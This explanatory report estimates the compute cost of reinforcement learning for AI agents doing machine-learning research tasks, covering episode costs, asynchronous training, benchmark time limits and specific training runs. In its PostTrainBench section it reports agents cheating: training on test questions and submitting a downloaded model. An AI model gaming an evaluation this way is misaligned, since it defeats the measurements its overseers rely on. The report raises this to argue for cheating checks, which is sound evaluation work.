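# The compute cost of reinforcement learning on machine-learning research tasks, and how many training episodes are feasible

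## What an episode is and what it costs

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring procedure turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. AI developers use this method on large language models. It takes the least compute when a computer can check the answer immediately, as with maths problems that have known solutions or code that comes with tests.

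Machine-learning research suits reinforcement learning less well. A language model can act as an agent that works in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter. It proposes an experiment, writes the code and reads the result. But no one can score the work until the experiment has run, which may occupy a GPU (the type of processor that does most of the computing in this field) for minutes or hours. Reinforcement learning typically needs thousands of such attempts. How much training a laboratory can do therefore depends on how much compute one attempt uses and how that adds up over a whole training run.

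### One attempt at one task

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one such task at Meta and describe it in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. The agent receives computer-generated pictures of road surfaces, blurred as if taken from a moving car, with labels for the damage in each. It must write a Python script that trains an image classifier on these pictures and predicts labels for a second set, whose true labels are hidden from it. A scoring program compares the predictions with the true labels and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.55 earns a silver medal and 0.68 a gold, modeled on the medals at Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

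The agent can run its script, read the error message or the score, change the code and run it again. Each action, together with the output it produces, is one turn. An episode, also called a rollout or trajectory, is the whole attempt, from reading the task to the final reward. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 20 turns per episode during training. The language model being trained is called the policy because it chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

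Zhou and colleagues set the reward between 0 and 1. The agent earns up to 0.1 for laying out its reasoning in the required format and 0.3 for submitting a valid file of predictions. As the score passes each threshold, the agent earns a further 0.1 for the median, 0.2 for bronze, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold.

### From rewards to an update

A reward of 0.7 means little until there is something to compare it with. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the comparison by having the policy attempt the same task several times. The policy picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Together they form a group, and the number of attempts is the group size, G. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each episode i from its reward r_i:

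A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four attempts at the road-damage task all follow the format. One never produces a valid file (reward 0.1), one submits valid predictions that do worse than the median (0.4), one reaches bronze (0.7) and one reaches gold (1.0). The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.34, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

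The update then changes the policy's weights once. It raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) that the policy wrote in the two better episodes and lowers the probability of those in the two worse ones. The algorithm divides each token's probability under the new weights by its probability under the weights that generated it. Once this ratio is too far from 1, clipping removes the incentive to change the probability further. The calculation excludes text that the policy did not write, such as error messages from its scripts. The updated policy then starts on a new batch of tasks.

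An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to estimate the expected reward, and that model is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO saves memory and computation by doing without the second model, but it needs repeated attempts at each task. This is a good trade when each attempt takes little computation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question, none longer than 1,024 tokens. Zhou and colleagues, whose agents had to run code at every turn, sampled four.

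Two features of this procedure matter a great deal for the cost. The first is that an episode yields one number, however long it lasts. All the tokens from up to 20 turns receive the same advantage, and the algorithm has no direct way of telling which turn made the difference. The other is that some groups yield nothing. If all four attempts had failed in the same way, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. This happens often in practice. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, report a run on software-engineering tasks in which, on average, the policy solved 55% of the problems on all 16 attempts, so that more than half of the groups carried no signal. When each episode occupies a GPU for 12 hours, a group of 16 like that wastes 192 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour, whether it is computing or waiting.)

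### The four parts of the cost

The cost of an episode in GPU-hours is a sum:

cost per episode = generating tokens + (GPUs held × hours held) + grading + share of the update

Generating tokens means running the policy, which reads the task and the history so far and writes the next piece of code. A sizable language model needs several GPUs for this, but those GPUs serve many episodes at the same time, so each episode uses only a fraction of their capacity.

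The second term covers the GPUs that run the agent's own experiments. Zhou and colleagues gave each task one H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The term counts all the time a GPU is reserved, including when it is idle, because no one else can use it while the policy generates its next script. If an agent takes 20 turns, each with one minute of writing and five minutes of execution, the episode holds its GPU for two hours and uses it for 100 minutes.

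Grading takes little compute for the road-damage task, since the scoring program only compares two lists of labels. It takes a lot if the grader has to rerun the agent's code from scratch or another language model has to read and judge the work.

The last term is the time that the training GPUs spend on the update, divided by the number of episodes in it.

Measurements from a coding run indicate the size of the first and last terms, generation and training. Chen and colleagues trained a model of 235 billion parameters with 192 GPUs for generation and 64 H200s for updates. The system finished 1.95 episodes per second, so each episode took about 98 GPU-seconds of generation and 33 GPU-seconds of training, or less than 0.04 GPU-hours in total. An episode that holds a single GPU for 12 hours uses about 300 times as much compute for experiments alone. Research episodes may well involve more text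 than these coding episodes did, but even ten times the generation and training would take less than half a GPU-hour. The second term alone is therefore enough to estimate an episode's compute when experiments take hours and grading takes little compute, but not when experiments take seconds.

### Adding up a training run

Four formulas carry the cost of one episode over to a whole run.

episodes = updates × tasks per update × group size

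total GPU-hours = episodes × cost per episode

wall-clock time ≥ updates × duration of the slowest episode awaited

GPUs needed at once = tasks per update × group size × GPUs per episode

Wall-clock time is the actual time elapsed. The third formula holds for synchronous training, in which the policy finishes every episode in a batch, then is updated before the next batch begins. The fourth gives the number of GPUs needed for experiments when all the episodes in a batch run in parallel. Generation and updates need additional GPUs.

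A hypothetical run has 16 tasks per update, a group size of 4 and 100 updates, matching the batch size, group size and number of training steps that Zhou and colleagues report. Each update requires 64 episodes, so the run requires 6,400. If every episode occupies one GPU for 12 hours, the limit they set when testing their agents on MLE-Dojo (a collection of Kaggle tasks), the experiments use 76,800 GPU-hours. With each update's 64 episodes running in parallel on 64 GPUs, the run lasts at least 100 × 12 = 1,200 hours, or 50 days.

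Adding GPUs shortens the run only until each of the 64 episodes in a batch has its own. With 32 GPUs, half of the episodes in each batch would have to wait for a GPU, and the run would take 100 days. With 64 GPUs, it would take 50 days. Increasing the number to 128 would save no more time, because the extra 64 GPUs would sit idle. They could not start on the next batch, since its episodes must come from a policy that does not exist until the current batch is complete.

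Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, their report on a training system called ROLL Flash, prove a more general version of this for episodes of uneven length. If K workers share N episodes with a mean duration of μ, and no episode lasts longer than L, then the batch takes at most

(N / K) × μ + L

Extra workers shrink the first term but do not change L. Lu and colleagues were describing the time a language model takes to write a long answer. *DORA* (2026), which describes another training system, reports that extra computing power does not speed up the longest answers, because memory speed limits how fast a model writes. Extra workers would not speed up a training script that runs on one GPU for 12 hours either. Uneven episode lengths also waste money. If the average episode takes 6 hours and the slowest takes 12, a laboratory that reserves 64 GPUs for the whole run pays for 76,800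 GPU-hours and uses half of them.

Shortening the 50 days requires changing something other than the number of GPUs in the pool. A laboratory can give each episode several GPUs, but this helps only if the agent writes code that can spread its work over them. It can double the batch and halve the number of updates, which takes 25 days on 128 GPUs for the same 76,800 GPU-hours, but the policy then changes 50 times instead of 100 and may learn less. It can also cut slow episodes short. In their coding run, Chen and colleagues started more episodes than they needed and dropped the unfinished or failed ones as soon as the batch was full, which meant discarding 60% of the episodes they had started. A laboratory still pays for the GPU-hours that discarded episodes have used, and on research tasks those episodes would tend to be the ones with the longest experiments.

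### Training without waiting

Asynchronous training removes the wait for slower episodes. The trainer updates the policy from the episodes that have finished, while slower ones, started by older versions of the policy, keep running. This lets a laboratory finish training in fewer days by using more GPUs.

Suppose the laboratory in the example above rents 192 GPUs and starts three sets of 64 episodes, four hours apart. The first set finishes after 12 hours, and another finishes every four hours after that. Each time, the trainer updates the policy and the freed GPUs start a new set of episodes with it. The 100 updates now take 17 days, but each episode is stale by two updates when it ends, because the trainer has updated the policy twice since the episode began. The same arithmetic, which leaves out the time for the updates themselves, gives the other rows below.

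| Updates by which episodes are stale | GPUs for experiments | Hours between updates | Days for 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 64 | 12 | 50 |
| 2 | 192 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 576 | 1.3 | 6 |

The finished episodes used 76,800 GPU-hours in every row. Asynchrony saves time here but not GPU-hours, because all the episodes take equally long and no GPU was idle to begin with. When episode lengths vary, it also saves GPU-hours, because GPUs no longer sit idle until the slowest episode finishes. Lu and colleagues found that, with the same number of GPUs, asynchronous training was up to 2.24 times as fast as synchronous training on tasks with checkable answers and up to 2.72 times as fast on agent tasks.

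Staleness is a problem because GRPO treats episodes as samples of the current policy's behavior. Training is on-policy when this is true. A stale episode shows what an older policy did, and its advantage compares it with other attempts by that older policy. There is some dispute about how much harm this does, and nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics problems and models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

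In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the maximum staleness allowed in training. The model improved more slowly over the first 400 updates when they allowed more staleness, and the delay was largest at a limit of eight. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that final accuracy fell for each of three algorithms as the number of updates made from one batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. Lu and colleagues, however, found that limits of two and eight led to about the same accuracy as synchronous training. According to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), stale episodes still carry a useful signal, and the damage comes from a narrow class of tokens, those in below-average answers that the current policy has become unlikely to write.

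These results conflict less than they seem to, because a run can improve slowly at first and still reach the same final accuracy. For machine-learning research, though, the slow start may matter more than the final accuracy. A hypothetical run of 100 updates would end long before the 400 updates that Li and colleagues plotted, so it might never leave the phase in which they saw the delay.

Training on stale episodes can also fail outright. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and S, the number of updates between weight refreshes for the copy of the policy that generates episodes. Some runs collapsed, with the average reward dropping abruptly and severely. The largest learning rate that avoided collapse was roughly proportional to 1/S. They used plain GRPO without any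 of the staleness corrections that other researchers have proposed, which would probably make the limit less strict. But if a laboratory does have to lower the learning rate to keep a stale run stable, it may need more updates to make the same progress. Those extra updates would use up some of the days saved by training asynchronously, and they would take GPU-hours that synchronous training would not have needed.

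Most asynchronous systems limit staleness. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AReaL delays new episodes that would exceed the limit. When new weights arrive, it also interrupts answers in progress and continues them with the updated policy. Li and colleagues target the time that finished episodes spend queued for the trainer, and discard some of the surplus. With this filter, they matched synchronous training on mathematics using 47.1% less GPU time.

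I doubt that a filter of this kind would do as much for 12-hour experiments.

In the table above, all of the staleness builds up while experiments are running, not while episodes wait in a queue, so discarding episodes would only waste the compute already spent on them. A filter that ranked episodes by age alone would also remove the longest ones first. Li and colleagues warn that this biases training on mathematics towards easier problems. On research tasks, it would favour quick experiments.

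Swapping in new weights partway through an episode creates a particular problem when the agent works on files. Chen and colleagues paused slow coding episodes and resumed them under a newer policy, which had to continue from half-finished edits that it might never have made itself. They suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate. An agent training a model would have much the same problem if it inherited a half-trained model and the old policy's plan for it.

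Zhou and colleagues rejected asynchronous training because of the mismatch between old and new policies. They trained on-policy and shortened the experiments instead, building tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each and limiting each execution to 90 seconds. An episode had at most 20 turns, so it could spend no more than half an hour running code.

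## Compute limits and use in machine-learning research benchmarks

The 12-hour episode in the example above came from a time limit. Such limits are the easiest figures to find on how much compute a research attempt might use, and most come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing agents. A benchmark's designers have to decide how long an agent may work and on what hardware, and they usually publish both. Fewer papers measure how much of that allowance agents use.

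### What one attempt may use

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. An agent gets 24 hours for each task on a machine with a single A10, an Nvidia GPU with 24 GB of memory. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 200 Kaggle competitions and allowed 15 steps and 12 hours.

Other benchmarks come closer to what AI researchers do. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. After each attempt, the benchmark's software reruns the agent's code on a fresh machine to check that it produces the results. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small language model trained only to predict text. The agents had to raise its score on one test, such as school mathematics or medical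 questions, using one H100, a much faster GPU than the A10.

| Benchmark | GPU | Time limit | Most GPU-hours per attempt | Tokens or API cost per attempt | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (Kaggle) | 1 A10 | 24 h | 24 | 1.7 million tokens read, 0.2 million written (measured) | Compares predictions with true labels |
| MLE-Dojo (Kaggle) | 32 GB of GPU memory | 12 h | 12, with one GPU | 0.75 million read, 0.12 million written (limit) | Compares predictions with true labels |
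| PaperBench (replication) | 1 A10 | 12 h, plus 12 h for the rerun | 24 | $400 (estimate) | $66 (estimate) |
| PostTrainBench (model training) | 1 H100 | 10 h | 10 | 1 to 29 million tokens (measured) | Tests the trained model and checks for cheating |

The GPU-hours in the table are all limits. The token figures for MLE-bench are averages for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. Those for PostTrainBench are averages for two more recent OpenAI models at several settings. The PaperBench estimates use 2025 prices, with OpenAI's o1 as the agent and its smaller o3-mini as the grader. Starace and colleagues chose the 12-hour limit for practical reasons, and PaperBench's rules set no limit on an agent's time or compute.

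Rank and colleagues also list API costs "per run", from under $35 to about $910 depending on the agent. These appear to be totals for all 28 combinations of model and test, because the one attempt they describe in detail, by Claude Opus 4.5, cost $4.62, while the list gives about $420 for that agent. If so, the average attempt cost about $33 for the most expensive agent and less for the others.

Whether tokens or GPUs cost more depends on the task. On PaperBench, tokens clearly cost more. Rank and colleagues assume a price of $2.50 to $3 per hour for an H100, so even on that faster GPU 12 hours would cost no more than $36, compared with $400 for the API. *ResearchGym* (2026), another benchmark of research tasks, puts the cost of a full pass at over $300 in API credits and about $360 in GPU time. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used about $2 of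 tokens and about $520 of GPU time. The agent launched long training jobs on four GPUs and wrote little in between. A laboratory that trains its own policy generates the tokens on its own GPUs, so API prices are only a rough guide to what it would spend on generation.

### Grading a replication

Grading a replication can cost more than the GPU time of the attempt. Each paper in PaperBench has a rubric, a tree of requirements that one of the paper's authors helped to write. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements at the lowest level, or about 416 per paper, and a language model judges them one at a time. For each requirement, the model is given the paper, the full rubric and the ten files of the agent's code that it has ranked most relevant. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens, roughly 30 times as many as o1-preview used in a whole attempt at a Kaggle competition.

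Cheaper judges make more mistakes. Starace and colleagues compared several judges with human graders using the F1 score, which is 1 when a judge makes no errors.

| Judge | Cost per submission | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

In reinforcement learning, the judge's errors would become errors in the reward. An experimental version of the judge cut the cost about tenfold in preliminary tests, which would make grading a much smaller obstacle if it remains accurate.

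Skipping the experiments also saves money. PaperBench Code-Dev, a reduced version of the benchmark, needs no GPU because the judge only checks whether the code looks right, which costs about $10 per paper. But o1's scores on the two versions correlate weakly (r = 0.48), so an agent trained on the cheaper version would be learning a somewhat different task.

PostTrainBench also needs a judge to detect cheating. Some agents trained their models on the test questions, and one submitted a finished model downloaded from the internet. The judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest score, 12 times in 84 runs. A laboratory that used such tasks for training would need this check too, because reinforcement learning would strengthen any cheating that earned a reward.

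### How much of the limit agents use

Agents can usually stop when they consider their work finished, and many do so early. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex stopped after an average of 53 minutes at medium reasoning and 1 hour 39 minutes at high reasoning. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged between 3 hours 44 minutes and 5 hours 29 minutes. These averages are between 9% and 55% of the 10-hour limit. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but agents often stopped well before the tenth hour, and the researchers discontinued the experiment.

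The gap between limit and use is even wider for the rerun of agents' scripts in PaperBench. Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours, but the scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average. Estimating the rerun's compute from the limit would overstate it by a factor of about 130.

Other attempts last until the time limit because the scaffold keeps them going. A scaffold is the software that passes the model's actions to the computer and the results back to the model. AIDE, the most successful scaffold in Chan and colleagues' tests, keeps prompting the model for improvements until 24 hours have passed or it has produced 500 candidate solutions. The two other scaffolds sometimes quit within the first few minutes, despite instructions to use the full time. The same competition with the same limit could therefore occupy a GPU for minutes or for a day, depending on the scaffold.

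### Idle GPUs and unneeded experiments

An agent that works for 24 hours may need its GPU for little of that time. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences well within the margin of error. In the logs they inspected from the two-GPU runs, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. A laboratory training that agent on those tasks could have saved the full cost of the GPUs. I would not assume the same of current agents, which are better at training large models.

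GPU idle time while the agent writes code matters most when experiments are short. If the agent writes for one minute and its script runs for 90 seconds, the GPU is idle 40% of the time. If the script runs for two hours, the idle share is below 1%. Research campaigns with long experiments fit this pattern. In *Athanor* (2026), several agents trained language models over four days. The agents were active for only about 9% of their time, and GPUs sat idle waiting for them for less than 1% of the GPU-hours. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent was active for about 10% of a ten-week project, and training or waiting in a queue took up the rest.

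GPU use also depends on the type of research. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) plots GPU activity for one agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, on six tasks. The agent kept all four GPUs busy most consistently when it trained language models from scratch or continued training existing ones on more text. During reinforcement learning, it used them in short bursts. When the task was to build a scaffold for another agent, it barely used its single GPU.

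An agent can also waste compute while its GPUs are busy. A trace from PostTrainBench shows Claude Opus 4.5 launching a training script on about 203,000 examples. After 5 hours 43 minutes, the script hit a time limit with 38% of its steps complete. That run took more than half of the trace's 9 hours 20 minutes. The agent then switched to 20,000 examples, finished that run, and later fit in a final run on 30,000.

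Pakhomov and colleagues tried to measure this kind of waste. They gave agents simulated GPUs, which replay recorded training runs at their original speed, and asked questions that an agent could answer without running every available experiment to the end. In one task, the agent has to decide which of nine optimizers (algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training) meet a stated standard. It is clear within the first half hour of training that eight of the nine cannot meet it, so a careful engineer would stop those runs there and finish in four hours. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 training jobs to the end and reached the right answer after 19 hours. Its utilization, the share of time that its four GPUs were busy, was an excellent 93% despite the unnecessary training.

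Across nine tasks, agents used 52% of the GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the remaining 26%. Pakhomov and colleagues had kept only tasks on which agents wasted time in earlier tests, and had dropped 12 of 28 candidates because the waste was too small. The percentages therefore show how much GPU time agents can waste on unfavourable tasks, but are weak evidence about research in general.

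Their results also show how much GPU time can vary between attempts with the same outcome. On a task about filtering training data, Claude Opus 5.5 ran the same 16 training jobs in each of three attempts and answered correctly every time. The fastest attempt held its GPUs for 6.9 GPU-hours and the slowest for 14.7. If the reward depends only on the answer, both attempts receive the same reward, so training does not favor the one that used less GPU time.

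Telling agents to keep their GPUs busy did not solve the problem. In Pakhomov and colleagues' tests with two models, the instruction reduced the time GPUs sat idle while a job was ready to start, but the share of unneeded work rose from 21% to 26%. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested an automatic reminder that appears when hardware use is low. Pakhomov and colleagues report that reminders of this type lowered scores on MLE-bench. They also note that even when reminded, agents ran little work in the background on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research tasks.

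Sharing GPUs is more promising for light tasks. *DataMaster* (2026) ran four Kaggle tasks at a time on each H20, another Nvidia GPU, so each hour of an attempt used a quarter of a GPU-hour. Its agents changed only the data, not the model or training script, which probably made the load easier to predict. Four agents trying to train large models on one GPU would slow each other down or run out of memory.

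### What a shorter limit costs in score

If agents gain little from their later hours, a laboratory could shorten episodes without losing much. Chan and colleagues let GPT-4o work on each competition for 100 hours and graded its best solution every hour. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added more slowly after that. Its medal rate was 8.7% with 24 hours and 11.8% with 100, so about four times the GPU time raised the rate by three percentage points.

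On PaperBench, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour of a 36-hour run. Human researchers started more slowly and overtook it after 24 hours. On MLE-Dojo, which also limited runs to 15 steps, o3-mini typically reached a high score within five, while DeepSeek-r1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept improving after that. Cutting the limit to five steps would therefore hurt some models much more than others.

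These curves are an imperfect guide to performance in shorter episodes, because the one-hour results come from agents that expected to have many more hours. An agent that knows it has only an hour might choose a smaller model and save a usable result sooner.

Rank and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the time limit. The untrained models scored 7.5% on average. With one hour, agents raised this to about 10–12%. With 10 hours, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% and GPT-5.1 Codex Max 19.7%. One hour therefore produced roughly a fifth to a half of the 10-hour improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, so halving its limit would have barely lowered its score, whereas GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at the end.

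Better agents also score higher with the same budget. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a score of 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 on PostTrainBench with the usual 10 hours and one GPU, compared with 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Rank and colleagues' tests. A curve measured with an older agent may therefore level off earlier or at a lower score than a newer agent's would.

Agents that are forced to keep working do not always score higher. Starace and colleagues modified their scaffold so that agents could not stop early and were prompted to work in small steps. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Because the prompts also changed, it is hard to say how much the extra time contributed to either result.

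### The cost of a group of eight

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so the smallest useful purchase is a whole group. For eight attempts, the figures above give:

| Task | GPU-hours at the limit | GPU-hours closer to actual use | Tokens or API cost | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competition, as in MLE-bench | 192 (A10) | From under 8 to 192, depending on the scaffold | 13.6 million tokens read, 1.6 million written | Almost nothing |
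| Paper replication, as in PaperBench | 192 (A10) | 97 | $3,200 | $528 |
| Hypothetical 8-hour research task | 64 (H100) | 7 to 44 | Up to $260 | Depends on the task |

The figure of 97 GPU-hours for a replication is based on all eight agents working for the full 12 hours and each rerun taking 5.5 minutes. The range for the research task is based on one GPU per attempt, with durations and API cost from PostTrainBench. At $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the full 64 hours would cost $160 to $192. If the task came with four H100s, as most of Pakhomov and colleagues' tasks do, the limit would be 256 GPU-hours. An H100 does far more computing in an hour than an A10, so the GPU-hours in these rows can't be used to rank the tasks by cost.

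Some groups would still give no training signal, because all eight attempts would earn the same reward. Chan and colleagues estimate that o1-preview would win at least one medal in eight attempts on 34.1% of competitions. With a reward of 1 for a medal and 0 otherwise, the groups on the other 65.9% would be wasted, at up to 192 GPU-hours each. A finer reward reduces this problem. Qiang and colleagues use the share of human competitors that the agent beats,

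s = 1 − p / N

where p is the agent's position on the leaderboard and N is the number of entries. Two attempts that both miss a medal can then still receive different rewards.

### From measuring agents to training them

Most of these limits suit a small number of attempts. Chan and colleagues normally ran each agent three times on 75 competitions, for a total of 225 attempts and at most 5,400 GPU-hours. Rank and colleagues ran their main agents 84 times each. The hypothetical training run in the previous section has 6,400 episodes. Designers of evaluations can give an agent a day per task, and have good reason to, since a short limit might hide what the agent can do. Training tasks only need to teach the right skills, so their designers can choose smaller datasets or models to make them quicker. MLE-Dojo, which Qiang and colleagues built for both training and evaluation, lets users set the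 time and memory limits.

Experiments can also become faster without becoming smaller. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that improve an industrial recommendation system. Training and evaluation took about 6 to 10 hours in early experiments, and a median of 3.54 hours after engineers sped up the process, partly by reporting metrics less often. Each experiment still ran on 64 GPUs, so the median one used about 227 GPU-hours, more than nine times the limit for an entire attempt on MLE-bench. Benchmark limits may therefore be far too high for a training environment built for speed and far too low for one that copies industrial research.

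Training could also make agents work longer. The PostTrainBench averages come from agents that often stopped early, but with the same scaffold, longer runs tended to score higher. If working longer causes the higher scores, reinforcement learning would favour it, and episodes would move towards the time limit during training. A laboratory that budgeted for the average length at the start could then run out of GPU-hours before training ended.

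## Training runs on machine-learning competition tasks

Researchers have trained several agents with reinforcement learning on Kaggle-style tasks. None of the successful runs waited for benchmark-length attempts to finish. Some shortened each episode to a single action, one shrank the dataset, and the most recent updated the policy while 12-hour attempts were still in progress.

Most of these projects test the trained policy on MLE-Bench-Lite, a set of 22 tasks from MLE-bench. Their main measure is the medal rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's score would have earned at least a bronze medal. Each medal adds about 4.5 percentage points, so some of the reported gains amount to one or two more medals.

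### Training on one action at a time

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, work on nine quick tasks and kept 10,000 of its attempts. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate these attempts (supervised fine-tuning). They then trained it with reinforcement learning, starting from 10,000 states taken from the same attempts. A state is everything the agent has seen and done up to some point, including the task description, its earlier actions and their results.

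For each state, the policy chose one action and received a reward for it straight away. This is a single-turn episode. The policy can practise the tenth step of a task without running the first nine, because GPT-4o-mini has already run them. An edit to the code that runs successfully earns

reward = (new score − old score) / (best human score − starting score)

Suppose the starter script for a task reaches 60% accuracy and the best human result is 100%. The reward for an edit that raises accuracy from 70% to 75% is 5/40, or 0.125. The reward is −1 for a crash or an invalid action, and 0 for an action that doesn't change the code, such as reading a file.

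Liu and colleagues also trained the same fine-tuned model on full episodes, with 39 updates for each method, and tested both agents on ten new tasks. The agent trained on single turns improved on the starter script by 15.91% on average, compared with 2.86% for the agent trained on full episodes, which took much more time to train.

Two tasks account for most of the 15.91% average gain. The agent raised its score by 72.89% on identifying whales and by 52.38% on cleaning up scanned documents, while the median gain over the ten tasks was only about 1.8%. The average gain on new tasks rose with the number of training tasks, from roughly 3% with three to 6% with six and 16% with nine.

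Collecting the stored states takes run time. GPT-4o-mini had up to 30 minutes per attempt, so 10,000 attempts could have taken up to 5,000 hours before reinforcement learning began. A laboratory can reuse the states in later runs, but they come from GPT-4o-mini's attempts, and a better policy might never reach them.

### Letting the policy create its own starting points

In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the single-turn episodes but had the policy produce the states itself. They trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 134 tasks from MLE-Dojo, excluding those that also appear in MLE-bench. Their system keeps a buffer of states, and each state determines whether the policy drafts a first solution, debugs a failed script or improves a working one.

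For each update, the system picks eight states and the policy writes eight scripts for each. The system runs all 64 scripts, computes the rewards for that update and adds the resulting states to the buffer. Later updates can start from these states, and the policy then has to debug a script that crashed or beat the score of one that worked.

The reward combines the quality of the new solution with its improvement over the previous one:

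R = 0.7 s + 0.3 × max(0, (s − s_prev) / (1 − s_prev))

Here s is the share of human competitors that the new solution beats, and s_prev is the share that the previous solution beat, or 0 if there was no working solution. A script that fails earns 0. If the previous solution beat 60% of competitors, a new one that beats 80% earns 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71, while one that still beats 60% earns 0.42.

The improvement term seems to matter a lot. In shorter runs of 200 updates, Cai and colleagues measured a medal rate of 37.30% with the formula above and 19.70% with s alone as the reward, which is below the untrained model's 27.27%.

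### How the system chooses states

Many states in the buffer would produce groups with no training signal, because the policy always solves them or always fails. Cai and colleagues therefore score each state by the rewards of its most recent group of eight:

potential = std(rewards) × (1 − mean(rewards))

If four scripts fail and four earn 0.6, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.3, so the potential is 0.21. If all eight fail, the potential is 0. For rewards of only 0 or 1, the potential is highest when a quarter of the scripts succeed, so the formula ranks states that are fairly hard for the policy above ones it solves half the time.

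The chance of choosing a state is proportional to exp(potential / temperature). The temperature starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 as the buffer fills. A state with a potential of 0.21 is only 1.2 times as likely to be chosen as a state with a potential of 0 when the temperature is 1, but about 8 times as likely when it is 0.1. New states start with a potential of 0.1, and the system gives less weight to states it has used in the last ten updates.

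This formula doesn't account for run time, so a state whose scripts take an hour is as likely to be selected as an equally promising one whose scripts take a minute, although it uses 60 times as much GPU time. Dividing the potential by the expected GPU-hours would make better use of a fixed budget but would also steer training towards quick experiments.

### Compute and results for single-turn episodes

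The run took two days on 16 H200s, with 80 RTX 4090s (a consumer GPU from Nvidia) to execute the scripts. That is 768 H200-hours and 3,840 RTX 4090-hours. The run had 400 updates of 64 episodes each, or 25,600 episodes in total. Each episode took about 0.03 H200-hours and 0.15 RTX 4090-hours (nine minutes). The RTX 4090 figure includes any idle time.

If each of the 25,600 episodes had lasted 12 hours, the same 80 GPUs would have needed 160 days. However, each episode in this run consists of only one script. An attempt of 20 scripts, at the same average GPU time per script, would use about 3 RTX 4090-hours and 0.6 H200-hours.

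Cai and colleagues tested the policy on MLE-Bench-Lite with 12 hours per task, and compared it with several alternatives:

| Training | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.27% |
| Plain GRPO | 34.85% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.36% |
| Full method without the selection formula | 42.73% |
| Full method without the growing buffer | 45.45% |
| Full method | 51.52% |

The full method raised the average from 6 medals to just over 11. The standard deviation over three tests was 6.43 percentage points for the untrained model and 8.57 for the trained one, so the 24-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between the middle rows are much less certain.

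Supervised fine-tuning on 14,000 examples from the reinforcement learning run gave a little over a third of that run's gain. It did not save compute in this comparison, because producing the examples required the run.

Cai and colleagues report the number of updates inconsistently, which affects these comparisons. They describe a run of 400 updates and state that every reinforcement learning variant had the same budget, but an appendix table lists 520 updates for the main run. With 520 updates, the run would have had 33,280 episodes, each using about 0.02 H200-hours and 0.12 RTX 4090-hours.

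The main run would then also have had 30% more training than plain GRPO. The medal rate rose by about 14 points between update 200 and the end of the run. If it rose steadily, the last 120 of the 520 updates would account for about 5 of the 17 points by which the full method beat plain GRPO, so most of the advantage would remain.

### Shrinking the dataset

In single-turn training, the policy never learns from a complete attempt. Zhou and colleagues instead kept full episodes of up to 20 turns and shortened the experiments. Their system, SandMLE, uses language models to create small tasks from 60 real ones in MLE-bench.

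The process has four steps, each with a language model in a different role:

1. A model reduces a real task to its basic structure, moves it to a new setting and adds a difficulty. The road-damage task began as one about recognizing animals in photographs, and the added difficulty was motion blur. The model also defines a hidden rule that determines the correct labels.
2. A model writes a program that generates the data and applies the rule. The program also trains several baseline methods, whose scores become the medal thresholds.
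3. A model writes the scoring program.
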